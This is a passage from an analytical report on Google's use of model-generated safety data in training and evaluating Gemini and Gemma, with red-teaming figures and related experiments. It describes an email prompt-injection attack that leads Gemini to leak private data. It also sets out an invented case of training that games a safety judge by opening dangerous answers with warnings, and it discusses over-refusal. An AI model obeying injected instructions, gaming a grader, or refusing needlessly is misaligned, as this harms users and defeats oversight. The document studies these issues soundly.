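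There is some reason to be cautious about this document. AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that the disclosure differs only minimally from the one for the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google gives the same answer about synthetic data in both, so it may have written the answer with Gemini in mind. Google also lists video among the pre-training data for Gemma 4, whereas the Gemma Team lists only web documents, code, images and audio. AIAL gave the document a C for transparency. For the part on synthetic and other data, it gave full marks for completeness and none for comprehensibility, meaning that Google had filled in the fields but a reader would struggle to tell from the answers what the data was.

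Two other documents are consistent with this but add little. *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (Seroter, 2026) describes the models as built from the same research as Gemini 3, which could mean shared methods, shared data or both. NVIDIA offers Gemma 4 to its own customers, and its card for the 31-billion-parameter model lists the method of labelling the training data as "Undisclosed".

### What filtering removes

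All four reports contain nearly the same passage on filtering. The team removes duplicates and examples that show certain personal information, unsafe or toxic model outputs, or a model that misidentifies itself. It applies these filters to synthetic data in the first two reports and to the post-training data as a whole in the reports on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The reference to "model outputs" is the only sign in the Gemma 4 report's tuning section that the training examples included text written by models.

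The team does not explain how it recognises an unsafe output or give a figure for how much it removed. A classifier, a prompted model and a human reviewer would each make different mistakes, and a strict filter would discard many acceptable answers on sensitive subjects.

Removing a bad response, unlike correcting it, leaves the student model with no example of how to handle that query. Suppose a teacher model refuses 800 of 1,000 adversarial queries, answers 120 safely and usefully, and breaks the policy on the other 80. Filtering out those 80 leaves only responses that comply with the policy, but it also removes the queries that were hardest for the teacher. Refusals make up 87% of the remaining data, and a filter for unsafe outputs does not check whether any of them were needless.

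The revision recipes for Gemini avoid this loss because they keep the difficult query. The Gemma Team may use the same recipes before filtering, but it does not mention them in any of the four reports.

The filtering passage also mentions refusals that have little to do with safety. The team adds examples that encourage the model to base its answers on the text it is given, express uncertainty, and decline when it would otherwise invent an answer. If a user asks for the middle name of an obscure medieval clerk, for example, the model may need to say it does not know. The team reports that such examples improve factual accuracy without making other results worse. They do not teach a model to recognise harmful requests, and they are synthetic data only if a model wrote them, which the team does not state.

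### What a Gemma model could inherit from its teacher

The Gemma Team does not discuss whether student models inherit safety behaviour from their teachers. The following account is an inference from how distillation works, and how much Gemma inherits, if anything, is unknown.

The simplest way for a student model to acquire its teacher's safety behaviour is imitation. If the teacher declines a request for a forged prescription and that response enters the SFT data, the student learns to decline similar requests. The response can pass on the effects of the teacher's safety policy, and of any human judgments and critic's grades that shaped the teacher's behaviour, even if the SFT data includes none of these.

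Distillation from output probabilities carries more information. The team gives this formula for the pre-training of the smaller Gemma 2 models:

minimise over P_S: Σ_x −P_T(x | x_c) · log P_S(x | x_c).

Here x is a possible next token (a word or word fragment) and x_c is the text so far. P_T is the teacher's probability for the token and P_S is the student's. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

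Suppose, for simplicity, that only two tokens can follow a harmful request, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer. The teacher gives the refusal token a probability of 0.9. The table shows the formula's value for three students, using natural logarithms.

| Student's probability of refusing | Value to minimise |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.47 |

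Training strongly pushes the first student towards refusing, but it also pushes the last student, the safest on this request, back towards the teacher's 0.9. So a student learns its teacher's failure rate along with its good behaviour. Likewise, if the teacher over-refuses, declining 20% of harmless questions about medicines, a perfect copy will also decline 20%.

For Gemma 2, the team also used distillation on text that the student had written. This helps because a student trained only on the teacher's good answers may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose the student starts to explain how to forge a prescription. The teacher then supplies probabilities for how the unfinished answer should continue. If the teacher would stop and decline, the student learns to do the same. But if the teacher's safety training affected only the opening words of its answers, the teacher may continue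 with the instructions, and the student learns to give them more fluently.

Several conditions limit what a student can inherit:

- **The teacher's own training.** A teacher that has only been through pre-training has little safety behaviour to pass on. The instruction-tuned teacher of Gemma 3's post-training is a much better candidate.
- **The prompts.** A student sees how its teacher handles a harmful request only if the training prompts include requests of that kind.
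- **The student's size.** A small model may not be able to learn a fine distinction. Its teacher might explain which cleaning products are dangerous together but refuse to help someone make poisonous gas, while the student learns to avoid the whole subject.
- **Later training.** Reinforcement learning can strengthen the inherited behaviour or weaken it.

The filter for mistaken self-identification is some indirect evidence that habits pass from one model to another. If a Gemini model writes thousands of answers and mentions its own name in some of them, a Gemma model that trains on them may introduce itself as Gemini. The team presumably filters for this because it has seen the problem or expects it. Names are easy to find and remove, but it would be much harder to detect excessive caution about medical questions spread thinly over thousands of answers.

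The student would also inherit nothing more from the teacher after its training ended. If Google later corrected a fault in the teacher, Gemma models that people had already downloaded would keep the old behaviour.

The Gemma Team tested the benefits of distillation, but only for general ability. In one experiment for *Gemma 2*, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks after learning from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, compared with 60.3 after training from scratch. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the team found that a smaller teacher works better for short training runs and a larger one for long runs, measured by how well the student predicted text. The team could have run the same models on adversarial queries and compared their violations, but it reports no such test.

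### The reports side by side

The table covers the technical reports on both families. It leaves out the model cards and the web page on Gemma 3n. The marks refer to safety data used in training:

- **Stated** means that the developers give the information for safety data, or for all data of that kind.
- **Partly** means that they give it incompletely, or only for post-training in general.
- **Absent** means that they do not give it.

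The last column does not count tests of finished models, because such tests cannot separate the effect of generated data from the effects of everything else in training.

| Report | Source of queries | Author of responses | Rater of preferences | Number of examples | Filtering | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0, December 2023 | Stated: people and models | Stated: mostly a model | Partly: RLHF, safety raters not identified | Absent | Absent | Partly: a claim without figures |
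| Gemini 1.0, revised | Stated: people, models and red teaming | Stated: people and models | Partly: people in general, safety raters not identified | Absent | Partly: translated data only | Absent |
| Gemini 1.5 | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Gemini 2.5 (includes 2.0) | Stated: people, models and red teaming | Stated: people and models | Stated: people, with a separate critic | Partly: an hourly rate, no totals | Partly: quality control with a model's help | Absent |
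| *Gemma* | Partly: people and models | Partly: people and models | Stated: people | Absent | Partly: unsafe outputs removed, no method | Absent |
| *Gemma 2* | Partly: real and synthetic prompts | Partly: mostly a larger model | Partly: labeller not identified | Absent | Partly: unsafe outputs removed, no method | Absent |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | Absent | Partly: distillation from a teacher | Stated: people | Absent | Partly: unsafe outputs removed, no method | Absent |
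| *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: unsafe outputs removed, no method | Absent |

Google's account of safety data grew fuller for Gemini up to the 2.5 report but shrank for Gemma. One likely reason is that the Gemma reports are mainly about the design and efficiency of small models, and the team covers training methods by referring to the previous generation. This saves space, but each reference is to an account that was already incomplete. The Gemma 4 report describes its approach as "similar" to Gemma 3's, and the Gemma 3 report describes an "improved" version of an older recipe without explaining how the team changed the safety data.

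The growing use of teacher models may be another reason. When a larger model supplies most of the answers, the developers of the smaller one have less safety data of their own to describe, and the important decisions are made in training the teacher. Google's account of critics and automated red teaming in Gemini 2.5 could then be highly relevant to a Gemma model, but readers can't apply it to any particular one because the Gemma Team has not identified the teachers. Naming them would disclose little and be very useful, and Google has already named the Gemini 3 family in its European form.

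Filtering is the only subject on which the Gemma reports are more consistent than the Gemini ones. This could reflect a difference in method, since a team that uses large amounts of another model's text needs to clean it, while a team that revises responses one by one can correct them as it goes. But the filtering passage has hardly changed in over two years, so the consistency may reflect how the Gemma Team writes its reports more than how it trains its models.

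The missing totals are harder to explain by the nature of the work, because Google has published such figures for a separate safety classifier. *ShieldGemma* (2024) reports that 100,000 initial examples were generated and that three people labeled each one selected for annotation. A classifier is a simpler product with a single purpose, so its data is easier to count, but a rounded number of safety examples for Gemma would reveal no more than those figures do.

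The lack of detail matters to developers who build on Gemma, because the team tells them to run safety tests for their own uses. The first two reports make clear that the post-training data was in English, so a developer would know to test other languages carefully. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 work in many more languages, but the team does not state which of them the safety data covered. A developer using Gemma 4 for health questions in Portuguese cannot tell from the report whether the model trained on any dangerous medical requests in that language.

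## What Google's own measurements show

Google publishes some figures on how often its models break the safety policy or refuse needlessly, mostly in *Gemini 2.5* and the model cards. Each figure compares one finished model with another. Several newer models do better than older ones on these tests, but none of the figures isolates the effect of model-generated safety data.

### Failures found by automated red teaming

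*Gemini 2.5* reports how often automated red teaming made each of five models fail. A failure is either a violation of the dangerous-content policy, which covers such things as promoting suicide, or an unhelpful response.

| Violations found | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 38.3% | 25.2% | 26.9% | 43.5% | 24.3% |
| Helpfulness | 9.5% | 8.1% | 6.6% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

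The next table gives the changes in percentage points, with the relative change in brackets.

| Comparison | Dangerous content | Helpfulness violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash | −13.1 (−34%) | −1.4 (−15%) |
| 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash | +1.7 (+7%) | −1.5 (−19%) |
| 1.5 Flash to 2.5 Flash | −11.4 (−30%) | −2.9 (−31%) |
| 1.5 Pro to 2.5 Pro | −19.2 (−44%) | −2.8 (−31%) |

The Pro models improved most on dangerous content. The Flash models improved in this category only with 2.0, and 2.5 Flash did slightly worse than 2.0 Flash while being more helpful. This fits the team's statement that it trained the 2.5 models to refuse less.

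The team does not state how many attacks it counted, so the rise from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash could also be due to chance. Two equally safe models would often differ by 1.7 points if each faced 1,000 independent attacks, but rarely if each faced 10,000.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 24.3% rate comes from attackers who keep adjusting their queries to make the model fail. Few users do this, so the rate doesn't measure how often the model answers dangerous requests from users. The team doesn't explain whether all five models faced the same attacks. If the attackers adapted to each model separately, the rates compare how hard the models are to attack, but if they developed most of their queries against an older model, the newer ones would look better than they are.

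### Changes since Gemini 1.5

The team also ran automated tests of policy violations, tone and helpfulness. It reports only how each newer model's score differs from a Gemini 1.5 model's score. It compares the Flash models with 1.5 Flash, and 2.5 Pro with 1.5 Pro.

| Measure | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, English text (lower is better) | −14.3% | −12.7% | −8.2% | −0.9% |
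| Policy violations, other languages (lower is better) | −7.3% | −7.8% | +1.1% | −3.5% |
| Policy violations, image and text (lower is better) | +4.6% | +5.2% | +6.4% | +1.8% |
| Tone (higher is better) | +8.4% | +1.5% | +7.9% | +18.4% |
| Helpfulness and instruction following (higher is better) | −19.7% | −13.2% | +13.6% | +14.8% |

These changes are probably in percentage points, since Google DeepMind describes similar scores in its model cards as absolute differences. If so, Gemini 1.5 Flash must have violated the policy in at least 14.3% of the English tests, because 2.0 Flash-Lite's rate cannot be below zero. The actual rates are otherwise unknown. A fall of 0.9 points for 2.5 Pro could mean a drop from 1% to 0.1%, which would eliminate most violations, or from 30% to 29.1%.

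All four models did better than their predecessors on English text and worse on images, although the team reports that none of the failures behind the worse image results were "egregious". The 2.0 models also became less helpful, which matches the team's admission that these models refused too often.

That drop is hard to reconcile with the red-teaming results. Automated red teaming found fewer unhelpful responses from 2.0 Flash than from 1.5 Flash, 8.1% compared with 9.5%, while the fixed tests put 2.0 Flash 13.2% lower on helpfulness. The two methods may use different definitions of an unhelpful response, or the attackers may have been poor at finding the harmless requests that 2.0 Flash refused. The team cites the red-teaming result as evidence that automated red teaming works, yet it showed an improvement in a model that the team considered too quick to refuse.

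The Pro models show a similar mismatch on safety. Dangerous-content violations fell by 19.2 points under red teaming, but policy violations on the fixed English-text tests fell by only 0.9 points. This may partly be because the fixed tests cover every policy category. Staff reviewed the failures behind the worse scores and found that they were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction. A model could improve a lot on dangerous instructions but lose most of the overall gain in these other categories.

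### Gemini 2.5 Flash against Gemini 2.0 Flash

Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the policy less often than 1.5 Flash on English text, but its safety scores were worse than those of 2.0 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports the comparison with 2.0 Flash. Violations rose by 4.1 points on text and 9.6 points on images for the April 2025 preview, and by 8.7 and 12.9 points for the later, generally available version. Google DeepMind marks all four increases as "non egregious".

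Subtracting one column of the team's table from another gives a second estimate of the difference between 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash. Both documents date from the same summer, so the estimates should roughly agree.

| Measure | Calculated from *Gemini 2.5* | Card, preview | Card, general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, text | +4.5 | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Violations, several languages | +8.9 | −0.49 | +1.55 |
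| Violations, image and text | +1.2 | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Tone | +6.4 | +10.1 | +12.7 |
| Helpfulness and instruction following | +26.8 | +30.1 | +33.5 |

Most changes between models go in the same direction in both documents, but their sizes differ. The regression on images is about one point in one document and 13 in the other. The most likely reason is that Google used different versions of its tests. Google DeepMind says in the card that it keeps refining its automated graders and updating its queries, and that the scores are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The Gemini Team gives a similar warning about its text tests. The models may also have differed slightly between the two documents.

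Google DeepMind defends the higher violation rates by citing the reduction in needless refusals and the manual review, which found mostly false positives or violations that were not serious. This is plausible, because an automated grader can easily mistake a villain's speech in a historical novel for hate speech. But if graders often make such mistakes, the reported improvements are also in doubt. Some of the violations counted against Gemini 1.5 Flash were presumably false positives too, and a later model could have lowered its violation rate by writing less of the harmless text that graders misjudge. Neither document mentions a review of the decreases in the violation rate.

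### Later Gemini cards

Google DeepMind still compares each new model with a recent predecessor. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports text violations 3.1 points lower than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and concludes that overall the newer model does better on safety and tone while refusing few requests without good reason.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card published in September 2026, gives these changes from Gemini 3.7 Flash:

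| Measure | Change in percentage points | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety violations | −0.4 | Slightly better |
| Multilingual safety violations | +5.4 | Worse |
| Image-to-text safety violations | 0.0 | Unchanged |
| Tone | +0.2 | Slightly better |
| Unjustified refusals | +1.1 | Slightly worse |

The unit is clear here, and unjustified refusals have their own line, unlike in the 2.5 Flash card. A model that refuses more should usually break the policy less, so a separate line lets readers check whether a safety gain came with more refusals. Gemini 3.8 Flash got slightly worse on refusals and considerably worse in other languages, so the results don't show a simple trade-off between the two.

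Google DeepMind calls the multilingual result a slight regression, but it does not publish the starting rate needed to judge that description. A rise from 40% to 45.4% would be slight, but a rise from 2% to 7.4% would more than triple the violations. It is also unclear from the result whether the safety data caused the regression. Google might have added too few examples in some languages, relied on a judge that performs poorly in them, or changed something unrelated to safety.

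Adding up the changes from one model card to the next doesn't give a reliable long-term trend, because the tests change along the way. A series of small improvements could hide a large decline if each new test happened to be easier.

### Improvements reported without figures

Some of Google's strongest claims have no numbers. One, since dropped from *Gemini*, is that the Gemini 1.0 safety recipe had mitigated most of the identified text harms. This is the closest Google has come to crediting a safety-data recipe with a result, but "most" could mean 51% or 99%, and the claim doesn't cover harms the team had not identified. It is also unclear whether "mitigated" means that the model stopped producing a harm or only produced it less often.

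The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes "major improvements in every category of content safety" over earlier Gemma models. It adds that unjustified refusals stayed low and that models of every size produced "minimal policy violations" on text and images. It is more precise about other abilities, such as the largest Gemma 4 model's score of 89.2% on a mathematics competition, compared with 20.8% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. A developer who wants to use Gemma 4 in a health service needs to know whether "minimal" means one violation in 50 attempts or one in 5,000.

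Google tested the Gemma models without safety filters, so the improvement, whatever its size, must come from the models themselves. In a test of a complete chat service, a better filter could produce the whole gain. But the Gemma test doesn't show which part of Gemma 4's training caused the improvement.

### What else changed between the models

To measure the effect of generated safety data, Google would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in that data. The reports on Gemini 1.0, Gemini 2.5 and the four generations of Gemma contain no such comparison, and neither do the Flash cards. (Outside researchers have run controlled experiments on similar techniques with other models.)

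Google changed much more than the safety data between Gemini 1.5 and 2.5. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Google revised the architecture, improved the filtering of its pre-training data, used more computing power for reinforcement learning and trained the 2.5 models to reason before answering. Any of these changes could affect safety scores. For example, a model that reasons first might recognise a disguised request for a weapon even if its safety examples had not changed. Google also changed several parts of safety training at once, so even a gain due entirely to safety training could have come from the human preference data.

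The team's prompt injection tests show how large these other effects can be. The attacker hides an instruction in an email, and the attack succeeds if Gemini sends the user's private information to the attacker when asked to summarise the email. The team introduced special training against such attacks only with Gemini 2.5. Yet between 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 96.2% to 68.0%, while that of another, which uses role-play and other inventive language, rose from 82.2% to 98.4%.

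The team links the rise to the newer model's greater abilities. It also suggests that 2.0 Flash-Lite resisted two of the attacks better than 2.0 Flash because it was less capable, not more resilient. A weak model may fail to carry out a harmful instruction and so look safer than it is.

The team credits the new training with the improvement in the 2.5 models, which is reasonable because all three kinds of attack succeeded less often against 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro than against the corresponding 1.5 models. But the difference between generations is a poor measure of the training's effect, because success rates had already moved by 16 and 28 points in opposite directions without it. The same problem affects the 19.2-point fall in dangerous-content violations for Gemini Pro, for which the team names no specific cause.

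### How a judge's blind spot can lower the score

Another weakness of the red-teaming figures is that Gemini models write the attacks, answer them and judge the answers. The following invented example shows how a measured violation rate could fall while users still received just as much dangerous information.

Suppose a judge model reliably recognises dangerous instructions unless the answer opens with a safety warning, in which case it passes the answer. An old model and a new model receive the same 1,000 adversarial queries, and both give dangerous instructions in response to the same 300.

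| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with dangerous instructions | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, answers that open with a warning | 50 | 180 |
| Violations that the judge counts | 250 | 120 |
| Measured violation rate | 25% | 12% |
| Actual violation rate | 30% | 30% |

The measured rate has fallen by more than half, but the only change is that more of the dangerous answers begin with a warning. Training could easily cause this. If the critic that graded the new model's answers during reinforcement learning also missed dangerous content after a warning, it would have given high grades to helpful answers that opened with one, even if the rest was dangerous, and the model would have learned to write more of them.

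A blind spot in the judge makes the score misleading when training moves the model towards dangerous answers that the judge can't recognise. This is more likely when similar models do the training and the testing. If both models had opened 50 of their dangerous answers with a warning, the judge would have understated both rates equally and the comparison would have been fair.

The red-teaming score and the resulting training data also miss problems that the attackers' queries don't cover. For example, teenagers might often ask about dangerous challenges in slang that the Gemini attackers never use. If the model answered these questions badly, even a perfect judge would miss the failures because it would never see the answers.

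Google's manual review would probably miss the problem in the table, because the team describes staff reviewing content that the automated tests have flagged. In the example, staff would read the new model's 120 flagged answers and confirm that the judge was right about each one. The 180 dangerous answers it missed are among the 880 it passed. A random sample of 50 of those 880 would contain about 10 dangerous answers, so even a small check of passed answers would be worthwhile. Google may carry out such checks, since Google DeepMind mentions refining its graders to reduce false negatives as well as false positives, but it does not publish how often either occurs.

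Google's figures do not show that a blind spot of this kind caused the improvements in Gemini 2.5. The fall in dangerous-content violations is large, and much of it may well be real. Scores from Gemini judges cannot establish how much, and evidence from other people or other models counts for more.

### Held-out tests, people and outside testers

Google has several checks that depend less on the models' judgment. The most systematic are the assurance evaluations it runs before release, on prompts that the developers never see. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body, uses the results when it reviews a release.

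*Gemini 2.5* reports that the 2.5 models violated content policies less often in most modalities than the 1.5 and 2.0 models, which had improved significantly on Gemini 1.0. The prompts were held out, so this is better evidence of progress than the red-teaming scores, but it is vaguer because the report gives no rates. The Gemini Team says strict comparisons between generations are difficult because it keeps updating the prompts as risks change. It could get around this by running the old models on the new prompts and publishing both rates.

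The assurance tests also found problems that a single overall score would not show. Violation rates were relatively high when the input included an image, which is consistent with the automated tests. They were also slightly higher when testers could see the model's reasoning, so the reasoning may contain some harmful content that the answer leaves out. In tests of bias, the models drew unsupported conclusions about people in photographs less often than Gemini 1.5 had, but they did so more often for people with lighter skin than for people with darker skin. Developers who used such responses as training examples without correcting this imbalance could pass it on to the next model.

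Google DeepMind found 2.5 Flash similar in safety to 2.0 Flash in the assurance tests, despite the increases of 8.7 and 12.9 points in the automated tests. The automated graders may have raised many false alarms, as the manual review suggests. Alternatively, the assurance prompts may include few of the creative requests on which the model had become more permissive. The published information doesn't strongly favour either explanation.

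Held-out prompts prevent a model from learning the test, but they do not correct a grader's mistakes. If a Gemini model with the blind spot described above graded the assurance tests, it would pass the same dangerous answers. *Gemini 2.5* does not state who or what grades them. Google DeepMind does report that specialist teams outside the development team tested Gemini 3.8 Flash by hand, and that its content safety was similar to or better than that of 3.7 Flash. The model also met the child safety thresholds that Google's experts had set. People can notice a dangerous answer behind a polite warning, although they can test far fewer queries than a model can.

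The most independent testers come from outside Google. Google asks external groups, including domain experts and a government body, to look for blind spots when a model has new capabilities or performs significantly better than its predecessors. These groups can try attacks that no Gemini model would write and decide for themselves which answers are harmful. But they too receive a finished model, so when they find a failure, they cannot tell whether it came from a generated example, a human rating or something the model learned in pre-training.

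## Controlled experiments on the same techniques

A controlled experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest the same, so that any difference in the results can be attributed to that change. Google's reports on Gemini and Gemma contain no such experiment on safety data, but researchers, some of them at Google, have run several on other models. The most detailed experiments are from 2022 and 2023 and used much weaker models than today's, so they are best read as history. Work from 2025 and 2026 deals mostly with what can go wrong.

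### Queries written by models and by people

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, both as a chatbot and as the author of questions meant to make that chatbot say something offensive. A smaller version of Gopher judged the replies. The chatbot and the judge stayed the same throughout, while the researchers changed the way Gopher generated the questions:

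- With only a one-line prompt, Gopher wrote half a million different questions. The judge found 3.7% of the replies offensive, which gave 18,444 failures.
- When the prompt also contained earlier questions, chosen mostly from those that had worked, the failure rate rose and the questions stayed about as varied.
- Fine-tuning Gopher on the successful questions gave a similar failure rate but less variety.
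- Reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward, raised the failure rate to over 40%.

The last result is less impressive than it looks, because 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible". Gopher mostly repeated one line of questioning that worked. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model could limit this repetition. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as effective and varied as those written by paid human testers for an earlier dataset.

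The human testers' questions were also more often offensive in themselves, at 36%, compared with at most 19% for reinforcement learning and 2.3% for the one-line prompt. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches find different failures and work best together. Google uses both for Gemini, but it publishes no measure of variety alongside its rate of thousands of prompts per hour, and the Gopher experiment shows that a high count can come from a single trick.

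Google researchers later worked on variety directly. Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *AART*, asked a PaLM model for lists of dangerous activities, kinds of text and regions of the world. They then had it write queries that combined an item from each list. This resembles the method in the revised Gemini 1.0 report, where models received policy-based instructions and keywords. The researchers counted how often words from the three lists appeared in their queries and in other datasets, and divided by the number of queries:

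| Dataset | Queries | Dangerous activities | Kinds of text | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AART | 3,269 | 0.384 | 0.148 | 0.410 |
| Simple prompts adapted from Perez and colleagues | 3,899 | 0.210 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Anthropic's human-written queries | 38,961 | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.016 |

The comparison favours AART, because its own recipe produced the word lists and the people who wrote Anthropic's queries weren't told to mention regions or kinds of text. But it does show that a model covers a developer's chosen subjects much better when the request specifies them than when the request is general. Coverage was still uneven, with five regions accounting for 53.4% of all mentions of regions and cockfighting among the five most frequent activities.

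The researchers also read 120 of the queries and judged 92.5% of them good enough for testing. They acknowledge that malicious and innocent queries can be hard to tell apart, as with a request for a poem about hate crimes in a particular region. An ambiguous query wastes only a little time in a test, but if it is paired with a refusal in training data, the model learns to refuse a legitimate request.

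AART does not report how often its queries made a model fail. Neither team trained a chatbot on its queries and measured the improvement, so these experiments are evidence about finding failures, not about the effect of training on them.

### What revised responses achieved

Bai and colleagues tested the two phases of Constitutional AI separately. This is useful because Google's recipe for Gemini 1.0 resembles only the supervised phase. Crowdworkers talked to two models at a time and chose the better reply at each turn, in 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The researchers turned these choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. From least to most harmless, the models ranked as follows:

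1. the helpful-only model
2. the model fine-tuned on revised responses
3. the model trained by RLHF on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness
4. the models trained by reinforcement learning on AI judgments of harmlessness.

Training on revised responses alone made a model safer than the helpful-only one, but not as safe as human feedback did, and it was less helpful than either RLHF model. If the same held for Gemini 1.0, the constitution recipe would have been a useful first step that still needed the later RLHF stage.

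Bai and colleagues also varied the number of revisions and the number of principles. The first revision removed most of the harmful content, and later ones made small improvements. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, but pure helpfulness scores fell. Using more principles made no clear difference to harmlessness.

Small models wrote safer revisions when they criticised the response first, but for large models the difference was barely noticeable. Many critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, even when the revision that followed was good. Google's description of its recipe mentions revising and choosing responses but not writing critiques. On this evidence, leaving out the critique would have made very little difference to the safety of a large model's revisions.

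### How a judge's probabilities become a label

The most direct comparison of human and AI preferences comes from Google. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, showed a judge model a conversation and two possible responses, numbered 1 and 2, and asked which was better. As in Constitutional AI, the label comes from the judge's probabilities for the two options, rescaled to add up to one. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", then

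P(response 1 preferred) = e^ℓ₁ / (e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₂).

Lee and colleagues added a second step, because a judge may favour whichever response it sees first or last. They asked again with the responses in the opposite order and averaged the two results. Here is an invented example with responses A and B:

| Order | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Rescaled preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is 1, B is 2 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80 |
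| B is 1, A is 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40 |
| Average | | | 0.60 |

The judge chose option 1 both times, so its two answers contradict each other. The average still slightly favors A, because the judge was more confident when it chose A. The final label is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B.

The reward model then learns scores that reproduce this label. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41, and an 80% preference to a difference of about 1.39. Training on a "hard" label of 1 for A and 0 for B would keep pushing the scores further apart, however close the decision had been. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels such as 0.60 worked much better than hard ones.

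Position bias was considerable in small judges. Lee and colleagues measured it on summaries of online posts, using three sizes of PaLM 2, the family of Google models that preceded Gemini:

| Judge | Chose the same position in both orders | Position it favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 Small | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 56% | Second (99%) |

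Averaging over both orders counteracts position bias because each response appears in both positions. It doesn't reduce a bias towards features of the response itself, such as length or tone, because these don't change with the order.

### AI preferences compared with human preferences

For their harmlessness test, Lee and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset of over 40,000 response pairs in which crowdworkers had marked the safer response. They trained one reward model on the crowdworkers' labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, then used each to train a copy of the same small PaLM 2 model. Human raters judged each response on its own as harmless or not.

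| Model | Harmless responses | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64% | 64% |
| Trained on human preferences | 76% | 78% |
| Trained on AI preferences | 88% | 91% |

Training on AI preferences instead of human preferences halved the share of harmful responses, from 24% to 12%. The difference was statistically significant, and longer responses do not explain it. In a separate experiment on helpfulness, with its own data and models, the two methods performed about equally. Raters preferred the model trained on AI preferences to the starting model 63% of the time, compared with 64% for the model trained on human preferences. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

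This is the best published evidence that AI preferences can make a model safer, but for several reasons it isn't proof that a model judges harm better than people do. One is that the human labels were hard, recording only a winner, while the AI labels were soft and could record a near-tie as 0.52 to 0.48. Lee and colleagues noticed in their evaluation that many responses were equally safe, so some of the 12-point gain may come from the format of the labels.

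The AI labels also did not match the human ones especially well. The reward model trained on AI labels agreed with held-out human choices 69.7% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the one trained on human labels. Yet the model trained on AI labels produced the safer chatbot. A developer who checks a judge only by its agreement with stored human labels could therefore reject a good one.

The harmless rate also takes no account of over-refusal, so a model could raise its score simply by declining more often.

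Bai and colleagues had tried to address this problem by asking their crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful responses over evasive ones when both were harmless. Their AI-trained models were almost never evasive and did well. However, they had collected the preference data for the human-trained model earlier, without that instruction, and crowdworkers had often rewarded evasion. That model was in effect tested on a different standard from the one it was trained on. The AI-trained models also started reinforcement learning from the model fine-tuned on revised responses, while the human-trained one started from a pretrained model. The AI-trained models' lead therefore can't be attributed to the AI labels alone.

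When reinforcement learning went on too long, the AI-trained models became harsh towards users who asked harmful questions, or added the same comforting phrases to most of their answers. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory responses seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

### Direct scoring and mixed feedback

Lee and colleagues also tried a method much closer to the critic in Gemini 2.5. They left out the reward model and had a judge score each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The score is the average of the ten numbers, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives 8 a probability of 0.6, 5 a probability of 0.3 and 1 a probability of 0.1, the score is 8 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 6.4. Rescaling this linearly to the range from −1 to 1 gives a reward of 0.2.

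On summaries, raters preferred the model trained with direct scoring 60% of the time over one trained on preference labels from a judge of the same size, or 56% after adjusting for length. Direct scoring probably did better because it doesn't need a separate reward model, which can lose some of the judge's information. A reward model also goes out of date as the model in training changes, because it has seen only responses from an earlier version. This result supports Google's later use of a critic, but the experiments tested direct scoring only on summaries and helpful conversation, and the judge's instructions were a few sentences, not a safety rubric.

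Google combines its critic with a reward model trained on human feedback. Lee and colleagues also tested a mixture of human and AI feedback on summarization and found no benefit over human feedback alone. Raters preferred the model trained on the mixture to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained on human feedback alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the researchers used both kinds of label to train one reward model, whereas Google's critic grades responses separately. Gemini's training is too different for us to predict from this result what Google would find, but the result is a reason to ask Google for a similar comparison.

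### Judges that reward an apology

Swapping the order of the responses cannot remove every bias in a judge. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models as judges of safety, checking whether each gave the same verdict when asked again, agreed with people, and changed its choice because of irrelevant features of a response. Apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%.

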